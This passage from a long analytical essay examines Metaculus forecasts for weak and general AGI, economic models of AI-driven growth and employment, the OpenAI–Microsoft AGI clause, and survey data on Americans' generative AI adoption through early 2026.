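| June 2026 | About 1,700 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 24 months |
| July 2026 | About 1,800 | 23 August 2028 | | 25 months |
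| Autumn 2026 | About 1,800 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | About 11 months |

The newest Metaculus figures are dated July 2026 in one place and October 2026 in another. The October date is far more likely. On 26 July the median forecast was still 23 August 2028, almost a year later than in the newest figures. The question also had 617 comments on 20 June, compared with 682 in the newest figures. It had taken about eight months to gain the previous 52 comments, so gaining another 65 by the end of July would have been unusually fast.

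### How little of the forecast fell on 2024

Forecasters in this series never thought 2024 was the likely year. They came closest in 2023, when they gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by July 2024 and their median date was around the end of 2025. If the probability between those two dates was spread evenly, the chance of weak AGI by the end of 2024 was about a third.

It fell after that. In the two copies from before December 2024, the 25th percentile was in December 2025, so the total probability for all earlier dates, including all of 2024, was less than a quarter.

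A date in 2024 was still possible after the year had ended, because the official date is when the winning system was first publicly described. Few forecasters expected a 2024 date. In July 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance to all dates before 28 December 2025 combined, so the chance of a 2024 date was lower still. A month later, it gave the same 25% chance to all dates before 9 January 2026.

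The newest range begins on 23 September 2026. If those figures are from October, forecasters gave a 25% chance that someone had already announced a qualifying system. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, is the obvious candidate.

### Why the date receded while models improved

The passage of time without a qualifying system explains much of the delay. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 1 September 2025. Suppose one of them reached that day, concluded that no system had qualified, and had learned nothing else about AI in the meantime. She would rule out the earlier dates and scale up the probabilities of the later ones in proportion. Her new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 25% plus half of the remaining 75%, or 62.5%. That is halfway, in probability, between the old median of October 2026 and the old 75th percentile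 of May 2029, so it falls in late 2027 or early 2028.

The actual median in late October 2025 was 17 October 2027, so the passing of time can account for roughly all of that year's delay. Oddly, ten months of better models did little to make the forecast date earlier.

From December 2024 to July 2026, the median stayed between 20 and 25 months ahead. A forecaster who always sees a 29% chance of weak AGI in the coming year will produce this pattern, since the chance of two years without it is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%. Her median date moves back by a day every day because her estimate of how close weak AGI is stays the same.

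Slow resolution is a poor explanation for late forecasts. Metaculus might take years to settle the question, but it would backdate the answer to when the criteria were met, so forecasters who expect a long dispute have no reason to choose a later date. Slow resolution could have affected the forecasts only if some forecasters overlooked this rule.

The video-game clause is a better explanation. If nobody tests a leading model on Montezuma's Revenge, better models won't resolve the question. Forecasters then have to guess when somebody will try, and it is natural to keep guessing "in a couple of years". The Manifold trader who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 did so partly because of the game. The Metaculus median was 18 October 2025 when that market opened, so reading the criteria closely gave a better forecast than the median in this case.

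Forecasters may also have come to read the other clauses more strictly. In 2023, people on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned how many forecasters had read the fine print, and one expected the general idea of "AGI" to influence forecasts more than the written tests would. Anyone who began with a loose idea of AGI and later learned that the Turing test required informed judges would have moved their forecast to a later date. Removing the limit on SAT exams made the criteria easier to meet, so it should have moved forecasts earlier.

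Forecasters' stated reasons do little to help choose between these explanations. In October 2025, Metaculus listed factors that users thought would affect the date. The two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

The general-AI question is a more useful comparison because it doesn't include the Atari game. Its median was October 2031 in 2023, July 2032 in the copy from before December 2024, June 2033 in October 2025, February 2033 in June 2026, and 8 November 2030 in the newest figures. The medians for both questions were later in October 2025 than in 2023, and both had moved much earlier by autumn 2026. This suggests a shared cause, most likely people's general impression of AI progress, in addition to any effect from the game. Astra's release would explain why both medians moved earlier in the autumn, but the timing alone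 doesn't prove that it did.

### Altman's small change and the predictions of upheaval

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AGI to make little difference at first. At the World Economic Forum in January 2024, he said it would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think". In December 2024 he told a *New York Times* conference that AGI would arrive sooner and matter less than most people thought. He expected life to go on much as before for a while, with the larger changes coming later, on the way to superintelligence.

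Altman had a commercial reason to set a low bar for AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft at the time limited Microsoft's rights to anything developed after AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from reaching it early. His claim is also hard to refute because he didn't tie it to a fixed definition. He can call a system AGI even if it changes little, and use "superintelligence" for a later one that changes a great deal. In 2025 he predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear while the world became much richer. That fits with what he said in 2024 only if his 2025 prediction was about a more advanced system.

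In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, said that most outsourced programmers in India would lose their jobs within a year or two. He was wrong, and India's technology industry still employed more than five million people in 2025.

In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The employment-to-population ratio, the share of Americans with a job, was 59.1% in April 2026, about 0.9 points lower than a year before, according to Convex's *Employment-Population Ratio Forecast 2026* (2026), a page from a financial-data company. An ageing population also pushes this ratio down, so the small fall isn't clearly due to AI. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so his prediction is still open.

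Metaculus forecasters were closer to Altman on this point. Metaculus' *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low* (2023) concerns whether the monthly ratio will fall below 51.3%, the level reached when businesses closed during the pandemic. In December 2024, forecasters put the chance at 0.1% for 2024, 3% for 2026 and 15% for 2030. By October 2025, they had lowered it to 1.9% for 2026 and 8% for 2030.

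In October 2025, forecasters saw an even chance that weak AGI would arrive by October 2027, about three years before the end of 2030. Yet the employment forecast for 2030 was only 8%. Unless the 45 people who answered the employment question had very different views on AI from the roughly 1,700 who answered Anthony's question, most of them did not expect weak AGI to put a large share of Americans out of work within three years.

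### Five years after AGI

In July 2024, Metaculus opened *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions about the longer-term consequences. Forecasters are asked to assume, unless otherwise stated, that AGI has not caused human extinction. The table gives the newest forecasts for several of the questions. The basic income figure is from July 2026, in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?*, and the others are from that autumn.

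| Five years after AGI | Median or chance | Middle-half range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output per year | 7.4% | 3.4% to 11.6% | 35 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |
| US inequality (Gini index, where 0 is complete equality) | 48.7 | 39.8 to 58.7 | 29 |
| People in extreme poverty | 6.5% | 3.2% to 8.3% | 35 |
| Deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people | 70.7 | 40.9 to 103 | 14 |
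| Universal basic income | 25% | | 181 |
| Human mind uploading | 4.5% | | 85 |
| Human extinction | 1% | | 168 |

These would be very large changes. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. At 7.4%, it would double in under ten. A fall in US employment from 59.1% to 39.7% would mean about one in three workers no longer had a job. Even the top of the range covering the middle half of forecasts, 55.6%, is below the current level.

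Very few people produced the economic forecasts, so a handful of newcomers can move them a long way. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment to population ratio?* (2024) had a median of 47.6% from 16 forecasters. The median was 37.5% in July 2025, with 23 forecasters, and 41.2% in October 2025, with 27. The ten-point change between December and July is about half the size of the predicted fall in employment.

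The growth forecast has been less erratic. The median for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024) was 9.3% in October 2024 and 9.4% in June 2025. The larger change since then has been in the 75th percentile, which fell from 23.3% in June 2025 to 11.6% in autumn 2026, so forecasters now give much less weight to the explosive growth that some had considered plausible. Only three people joined in that time, so existing forecasters probably changed their minds or lost influence as their forecasts aged.

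Metaculus' older question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) is about the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any earlier year. In January 2025, its 63 forecasters expected this about four years after AGI. One year of 25% growth and four of 3% average 7.1% a year, close to the forecast in the table, so the two questions may describe much the same future, even though this one sounds far more dramatic. The range was wide, though, from 1.9 years *before* AGI to 14.8 years after it.

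Combining the medians into one picture of the future would be a mistake, because different people answered each question. Someone who expects employment to collapse may not be the person who expects fast growth. For example, in late 2025, forecasters gave widely available radical life extension a 65% chance. Yet the median in will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (2024) was a score of 5.18, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 10, on which the world average has recently been about 5.5. Perhaps forecasters expected people to live much longer and be slightly less happy, but more likely the two groups had different futures in mind.

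The extinction forecast, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), has more participants. It stood at 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters. Its weakness is different: the scoring system rewards only low answers, because a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction will never collect points for it. *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, which announced the series on the effective altruists' forum, gives its author's personal estimate of the chance of doom as around 60%, far above the crowd's forecast. That figure had no five-year limit and may have covered more than extinction, but these differences hardly explain such a large gap.

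Economists and other specialists expected much smaller changes than the Metaculus forecasters did. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the United States. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Official and private baseline forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

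Karger and colleagues also described a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that scenario, experts expected growth of about 4% a year. They also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. The employment ratio counts only people with jobs, so the two measures differ, but a fall of seven points over a quarter of a century is still much smaller and slower than one of nineteen points within five years of AGI.

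They found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. Two people can therefore agree on the year AGI will arrive and still expect very different lives after it. A better median date for Anthony's question would do little to resolve this disagreement.

### Which AGI starts the clock

The series' titles and introduction refer only to "AGI", but the five years would start at very different times under Metaculus' two main definitions. On the latest median forecasts, they would end in September 2032 if counted from weak AGI and in November 2035 if counted from the first general AI system.

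The harder, general-AI definition is more likely the intended one. Metaculus usually includes the word "weak" when it means the easier milestone, as in its question about how many months will pass between "a (weak) AGI" and superintelligence. The employment forecasts also fit the harder definition. An 8% chance of a collapse in 2030 and a ratio of about 40% five years after the milestone are difficult to reconcile if the milestone is expected in 2027, but easy to reconcile if it is expected in 2033.

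The closing date is evidence that the series meant weak AGI. The questions close in January 2036, so AGI would have to arrive by the beginning of 2031 for five years to pass. That closing date was an odd choice in 2024 if the series meant the general-AI question, whose median was then after 2031. With weak AGI, it would have left several years to spare. Metaculus can extend a question, so the closing date is weaker evidence than the wording and the employment forecasts.

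If the harder definition applies, the table is a poor guide to life after *weak* AGI. The period it covers would begin when a system could assemble a model car and pass a difficult academic exam, probably several years after the first weakly general system arrived.

The newest median forecast for superintelligence is 28.1 months after weak AGI, with a middle-half range of 8 to 117 months. Added to the median date for weak AGI, this gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Taken at face value, these dates put superintelligence before general AI, which is absurd if the words have their ordinary meanings. But medians don't have to add up, especially when the ranges are so lopsided and different people answer each question. A superintelligent system might also lack the robotic skills that the general-AI question requires.

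Surveys of AI researchers are also sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues say the dates are 69 years apart because full automation also requires economic deployment.

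This seems to be a mistake, because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Most of the 69-year gap probably comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks. Language models drafted most of the RAND report and researchers checked it, which may be why the error wasn't caught.

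### Why nobody can check the forecasts for calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. When she forecasts dates, about half of the outcomes should fall between her 25th and 75th percentiles. If only two of twenty unrelated events fall inside those ranges, the ranges are too narrow. This test needs many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and neither of Metaculus' two main AGI questions has resolved.

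Resolving Anthony's question would be only a weak test of the forecasts, because it would produce just one date. Even a well-calibrated forecast leaves a 25% chance that the date falls before its middle 50% range and a 25% chance that it falls after, so neither result would show that the forecasters had done badly. The many earlier versions of the forecast don't add many more tests because they all concern the same event. For example, if the July 2025 forecast turns out to be two years too early, the August 2025 forecast will be too.

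The median date forecast in spring 2023 has passed without an official answer. This is slight evidence of overconfidence, since a well-calibrated forecaster's median date would pass before the event half the time. The evidence is even weaker because a panel could still decide that a system from 2025 had qualified and backdate the answer.

The forecasts for five years after AGI are even harder to check, because nobody can score them until those five years have passed. On the general-AI definition, the newest forecast puts the chance of AGI before 26 March 2028 at only 25%, so they probably can't be scored before 2033. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time a question closes, Metaculus may have to extend the question or annul it without scoring anyone. Forecasters therefore have less reason to work on these questions than on ones about next month.

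The 33 questions also aren't independent tests, because they all depend on the same kind of AGI arriving in the same world. One false assumption, for example about how quickly companies adopt AGI, could make the forecasts for growth, employment and poverty all wrong.

In the announcement of the series, the author says he would basically defer to the community prediction on short-term geopolitics but, given the short track record, would want to examine forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to some of the long-term predictions. He therefore encouraged people to explain their answers in comments. Few did, and in autumn 2026 the growth question had three comments and the employment question had four.

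Questions about AI and jobs that resolve sooner will provide some tests before then, as long as enough people answer them. One Metaculus question is about whether employment in finance and professional services in the United States will fall by more than 1% in a single month before 2030. In October 2025 the forecast was 50%, based on answers from three people. By June 2026 eleven people had answered, and the forecast was 6%.

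## Why passing tests and changing daily life can come apart

Experts disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and economic theory can support either side. Some think it would change ordinary life slowly, because people first have to turn a new technology into products and rearrange their work around it. Others think AI that could replace people in most tasks would make the economy grow many times faster than it does now. They disagree mainly about how much else has to happen before a capable system has large effects.

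### From a test score to a changed day

In an invented example, Priya handles repairs for a company that lets 400 flats. When tenants write to her, she works out what is wrong, sends a plumber or an electrician, and approves the bill. Her company buys a model that has passed all four of Anthony's tests.

The tests show that the model can follow an ordinary sentence, so it can probably sort Priya's messages and draft replies. Whether this saves her time depends largely on how reliable it is. The pronoun test allows one error in ten. If a repair takes 20 steps and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole repair right only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Priya has to check its work either way, and if checking a reply takes her seven minutes and writing it herself would take ten, she saves three.

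Messages are also only part of her job. If they take up 30% of her week and the model handled them all instantly, she could deal with at most 43% more repairs. The rest of her work depends on things the tests don't cover. For example, she knows that the tenant in flat 12 reports minor leaks as floods, and that one plumber never answers on Fridays. If the model has no lasting memory, someone has to tell it these things every time. It also can't go and look at damp in a bedroom.

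The company then faces obstacles of its own. The law or an insurer may require a person to approve gas repairs. Running the model and connecting it to the company's records must cost less than the hours it saves. And if tenants still wait four days for a plumber, faster replies will hardly change their lives. The company would gain more by letting the model book plumbers directly, but that would require new contracts and spending rules, and probably a different job for Priya. Even then, the effect wouldn't appear in national statistics until many other companies had done the same and found a use for the time they saved.

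The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide this process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the legal journal Jotwell, creating a language model is an invention, using it to power a legal research tool is an innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. The four weak-AGI tests measure only invention.

Some effects don't require most of these steps, because people can use a chatbot at home without waiting for an employer to reorganise anything. A 2025 guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, notes that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that chatbots seem to feed, surprised most observers, but that many widely predicted harms, such as election manipulation, had not materialised.

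### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The electrification of factories is the best-known example of a technology whose benefits came slowly. The economic historian Paul David used it in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. After electric motors became available in the 1880s, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

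The large gains came in the 1920s, after many factories had given each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The change took about forty years, partly because owners were reluctant to scrap factories that still worked. Using a model to draft Priya's emails while everything else stays the same is rather like installing one big motor in an otherwise unchanged factory.

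The economist Paul Krugman agrees that this history helped economists predict the delayed payoff from information technology, but he gives equal weight to two other episodes. Radical new technologies did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War. Information technology did drive a boom in the 1990s and 2000s, but it ended disappointingly early, so a long delay does not guarantee a large payoff.

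Reorganisation can also lower measured productivity at first. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) explains that a general-purpose technology can require large investments in organisation and other intangible assets, which official figures initially miss. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and five of them stop production for a year to redesign the firm's procedures. Measured productivity falls by 5%, although the firm is building something valuable. If the new procedures then allow 100 workers to make 110 units, measured output rises from 95 to 110, which exaggerates that year's improvement.

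Weak productivity figures soon after 2024 therefore don't rule out an effect from AI. That doesn't mean a boom is coming, because a firm that had wasted five people's time would record the same fall in productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the general case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so they don't rule out a transformation, but they expect it to take decades. Their follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), lists bottlenecks such as developing useful products, training workers, reorganising companies, and establishing laws and norms. They also point out that growth averaged less than 3% a year even in the Industrial Revolution, and was remarkable for how many decades it lasted. They expect people to move to other tasks as AI takes over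 some of their current ones.

One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that electrification required wiring and new buildings, whereas people can use a chatbot on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that access was never the only bottleneck. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a more basic objection, that a gradual start doesn't make a technology continuous with earlier ones. This seems right, since the first few years could be slow whether or not AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

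The length of the delay depends largely on whether AI could reorganise firms itself. A chatbot that people have to supervise leaves managers with all the work of redesigning a firm. A system that could redesign the firm, or start a competing one without the old procedures, would remove one of the main causes of delay, though it would still need customers, permits and, in many industries, buildings.

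### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu circulated a calculation that puts a number on the modest view, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. His method relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy as a whole saves about 0.1%. The calculation for the United States has four steps:

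1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
2. Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of the total.
3. In experiments, AI tools saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving on an affected task is about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years.

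This is less than 0.07% a year, far too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity. If a household's $60,000 income rose by the full 0.66%, it would gain about $400 a year by the end of the decade. Acemoglu also thought 0.66% was too high, because the experiments involved easy-to-learn tasks. Many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success, and accounting for them lowers the estimate to below 0.53%.

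A worker whose tasks are all affected would notice much more than the national average suggests. She might finish her usual work in about three-quarters of the time, while national total factor productivity grew by less than a tenth of a percent a year.

Changing the inputs shows what it would take for the effect to become visible nationally:

| Share of tasks affected | Cost saving on those tasks | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
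|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 4.6% | 100% | 4.6% | 0.45% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 1.8% |

The formula is most accurate for small changes, so the last row is only a rough guide. The second row shows that even if AI did its 4.6% of tasks for free, TFP would rise by less than half a percentage point a year. To reach the growth in the last row, firms would have to use AI for far more kinds of work. TFP in the United States has grown by roughly 1% a year or less in recent decades, so an extra 1.8 points would be easy to notice.

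Economists can accept this method and still disagree about the inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for instance, applies the method to a wider range of occupations. Acemoglu's inputs also look dated, because the 23% came from research on computer vision and the savings came from experiments with early chatbots and similar tools.

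*Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for leaving out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, especially through research. It argues that even a fairly mild change, such as more fields making advances with computer-intensive methods, could double the rate of productivity growth. The criticism is fair, because Acemoglu's formula counts savings on existing tasks and can't capture faster invention. But the doubling is a possibility rather than an estimate, and new inventions would be adopted just as slowly.

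### The argument for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines the opposite theory. It counts growth as explosive in any year when world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. At that rate, the economy would double in less than three years.

One argument is that an economy can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, and that AI that could flexibly replace human labour would change this. A company could spend its profits on more AI workers, then spend the profits from their work on still more.

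The effect is strongest if AI workers also do research. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital, which now includes AI workers. If β is 1 and A stays fixed, doubling K doubles output. But some of that output pays for research, which raises A, so output more than doubles. New ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which counteracts this effect.

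The ratio λ/φ measures this balance. It is high when extra research effort is productive and low when ideas quickly get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. One estimate puts the ratio for the United States at about 0.32, so any β above 0.68 is enough. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about research, provided that AI can replace labour.

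Growth could also explode without any new technology if AI workers were cheap enough. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler model, this happens if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where c is the cost of the computing needed for one human-equivalent AI worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Suppose that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second. At 2023 hardware prices, an AI worker would cost about $15,000, and a savings rate of 20% would be enough. If it takes ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced.

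The result therefore depends on a very uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu note that hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold error in a little over eight years. But their estimate leaves out the cost of robots, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000.

They also consider partial automation. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can't do cheaply, and let ρ be a negative number that measures how badly a shortage in one task holds up the others. If AI does unlimited amounts of everything else, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). If f is 10% and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold, because all workers and equipment move to the remaining tenth of tasks. If half the tasks still need people, output rises only fourfold.

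Speed also matters. A hundredfold increase over ten years means growth of 58% a year, but over fifty years it means less than 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu put less weight on this argument than on the others, partly because the supply of AI would be limited. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force.

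Erdil and Besiroglu think governments are unlikely to prevent all this, since the economic and military rewards of AI would be so large. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. This example is better evidence about how technology spreads between countries than about how well rules work within one. A law that requires a doctor to approve every prescription is much easier to enforce than a ban on carrying blueprints abroad.

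Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

Newer models focus on the work that AI can't do. In a 2025 paper, Pascual Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth would require either an unlimited supply of it or an unlimited rise in the value of each extra unit. In his model, AI eventually automates all such tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers the case where at least one essential physical task can't be automated, so human labour remains necessary however much computing power the economy has.

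*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti (2026) as finding that automation produces explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production, and proposes that verification is the last one. Even if AI does 99% of the work, people still have to do the 1% that is essential oversight.

If AI can do all but 1% of tasks, the remaining 1% may limit output less than it seems. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, output could still rise a hundredfold if everyone moved into those tasks, even if no other tasks could substitute for them. Growth would eventually slow, but people's lives would be very different by then. The harder problem is that most people may be unable to check an AI's work, so they couldn't all move into oversight.

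These different assumptions lead to very different forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios for world economic growth. In one of the most cautious, growth rises to only 2.19% a year. In another, based on work by Korinek and Suh, it reaches 18% by 2045. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that 30% is possible by the end of this decade.

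Ten years of growth at 20% a year would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress. Matt Clancy, an economist quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, doubts that we can learn much about growth this fast from growth models. Economists build their models by leaving out details that seem unimportant at normal growth rates, and nobody knows which of these would matter at 20%. This is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of explosive growth, but it doesn't show that such growth is impossible.

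### Which premises the weak-AGI tests support

A system that passed the four tests would satisfy few of the conditions for explosive growth:

| Premise | What a pass would show |
|---|---|
| AI can replace people in most tasks | Little, because the tests cover conversation, pronouns, school mathematics and one game |
| AI can do physical work | Nothing |
| AI can do original research | Nothing |
| An AI worker costs less than a person | Nothing, because the criteria don't limit computing costs |
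| AI can work for long periods without supervision | A little, from the video game |
| AI can learn unfamiliar tasks quickly | Something, if the system hasn't relied on written guides to the game |
| Developers can make many copies | Nothing new, because this is true of any software if there is enough hardware |

The only premise that clearly holds is that the system can be copied. That was also true of chess programs, but a million copies of a chess program can't run a hospital. Copying speeds up growth only when the system can do a wide range of valuable work.

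The best argument for the tests is that they might be useful warning signs. A system that can fool informed judges for 25 minutes probably knows a great deal about ordinary life, and some of that knowledge would help it at work. But its developers could get much better evidence by measuring its performance at work directly. The tests could also miss an important system, such as an AI that greatly accelerated drug research but did poorly at Montezuma's Revenge.

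### What a declaration could do by itself

*AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology, argues that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for how businesses should plan or governments should act. This is sensible advice, because an announcement doesn't change what a model can do, but it is less convincing as a prediction of how people would behave.

After an announcement of AGI, investors might buy shares in AI companies, which would affect pension funds. An employer who believed the announcement might stop hiring, which would hurt the people who would have gotten those jobs, even if the model could never have done the work. Legislators might pass new rules or spend more money on a supposed race with China. AI companies know that calling a system AGI can have such effects. According to the same essay, they have enormous incentives to do so, because their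 valuations may partly depend on having promised AGI.

For several years, declaring AGI also had contractual consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, whose partnership began in 2019 with a $1 billion investment. Under the AGI clause, Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). *Why there is no AGI*, a newsletter post, says that OpenAI's board could make this decision alone. In December 2024, however, The Information reported that the companies had agreed to define AGI financially, as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

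A board vote in 2024 might therefore have transferred very valuable rights, or at least started an expensive lawsuit, without any improvement in AI. Customers would probably have noticed little at first, because Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's earlier models. A Metaculus decision that weak AGI had arrived would not have triggered the clause.

The companies weakened the clause in October 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner, and an independent panel would have to verify any declaration that AGI had been reached.

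They removed the clause on 27 April 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts this as at least the third revision of their agreement since the start of 2025. The immediate reason was apparently commercial. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft worried that this would breach their contract, according to reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

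Under the terms published by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The panel no longer exists, and OpenAI has no formal obligation to announce whether it has reached AGI. If it announced AGI now, neither the licence nor the payments would change.

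## How people used AI from 2024 onward

If the AI of 2024 changed daily life, the effect should have appeared first at home, where people can start using it without waiting for an employer. By late 2024, roughly 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI, but only about 10% used it every day. Use has grown steadily since then, without a jump that would suggest a much more general system had arrived.

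### The first national survey

The best evidence on 2024 comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The three economists added questions to an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which 5,014 people answered in August and 5,329 in November. The survey copies much of the government's monthly employment survey, so they could weight the answers to match the working-age population.

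In August, 39.4% of all respondents used generative AI at work, outside work, or both, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*. The survey first defined generative AI as AI that "creates text, images, audio, or video in response to prompts" and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions. The others answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a matching question about use outside work.

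Someone who had tried ChatGPT twice could reasonably answer "yes", so the follow-up questions on frequency are more informative than the headline. These are the results for the two waves combined:

| Late 2024 | Every day last week | Some days last week | Not last week | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 9.2% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 39.6% |
| At work (employed people; workdays) | 9.0% | 13.9% | 3.6% | 26.5% |
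| Outside work | 5.2% | 21.9% | 6.6% | 33.7% |

About a third of people who used generative AI at work spent an hour or more with it on the days they used it, and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes. Users found it most helpful for writing messages and other text, followed by administrative tasks and summarising or translating. Bick and colleagues estimated that between 1.3% and 5.4% of all American working hours in November involved generative AI.

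In the November wave, people who had used AI at work also estimated how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. A third said an hour or less over the week, and a fifth said four hours or more. Users saved an average of 5.4% of their working hours. The average across all workers was 1.4%, since most didn't use AI and so saved nothing.

The sample came from a commercial panel of online survey takers, who may be keener on new technology than other people. Bick and colleagues checked this by putting the same questions to a different online panel in December, where 40.7% used generative AI. They also compared their figure for ChatGPT with one from the Pew Research Center, which recruits people by post and includes those without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, while 29% in the later survey said they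 used it. The dates and wording don't quite match, but neither comparison suggests a large overcount.

### Steady growth to 2026

The economists have repeated the survey every quarter and revised the early results. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts use in late 2024 at 45%, about five points higher than the working paper did. Comparing the original 39% with a figure from 2026 will therefore exaggerate the growth. The table uses Bick, Blandin and Deming's revised series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

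| Quarter | Any use | Use outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 36.0% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 48.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 49.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 51.3% |
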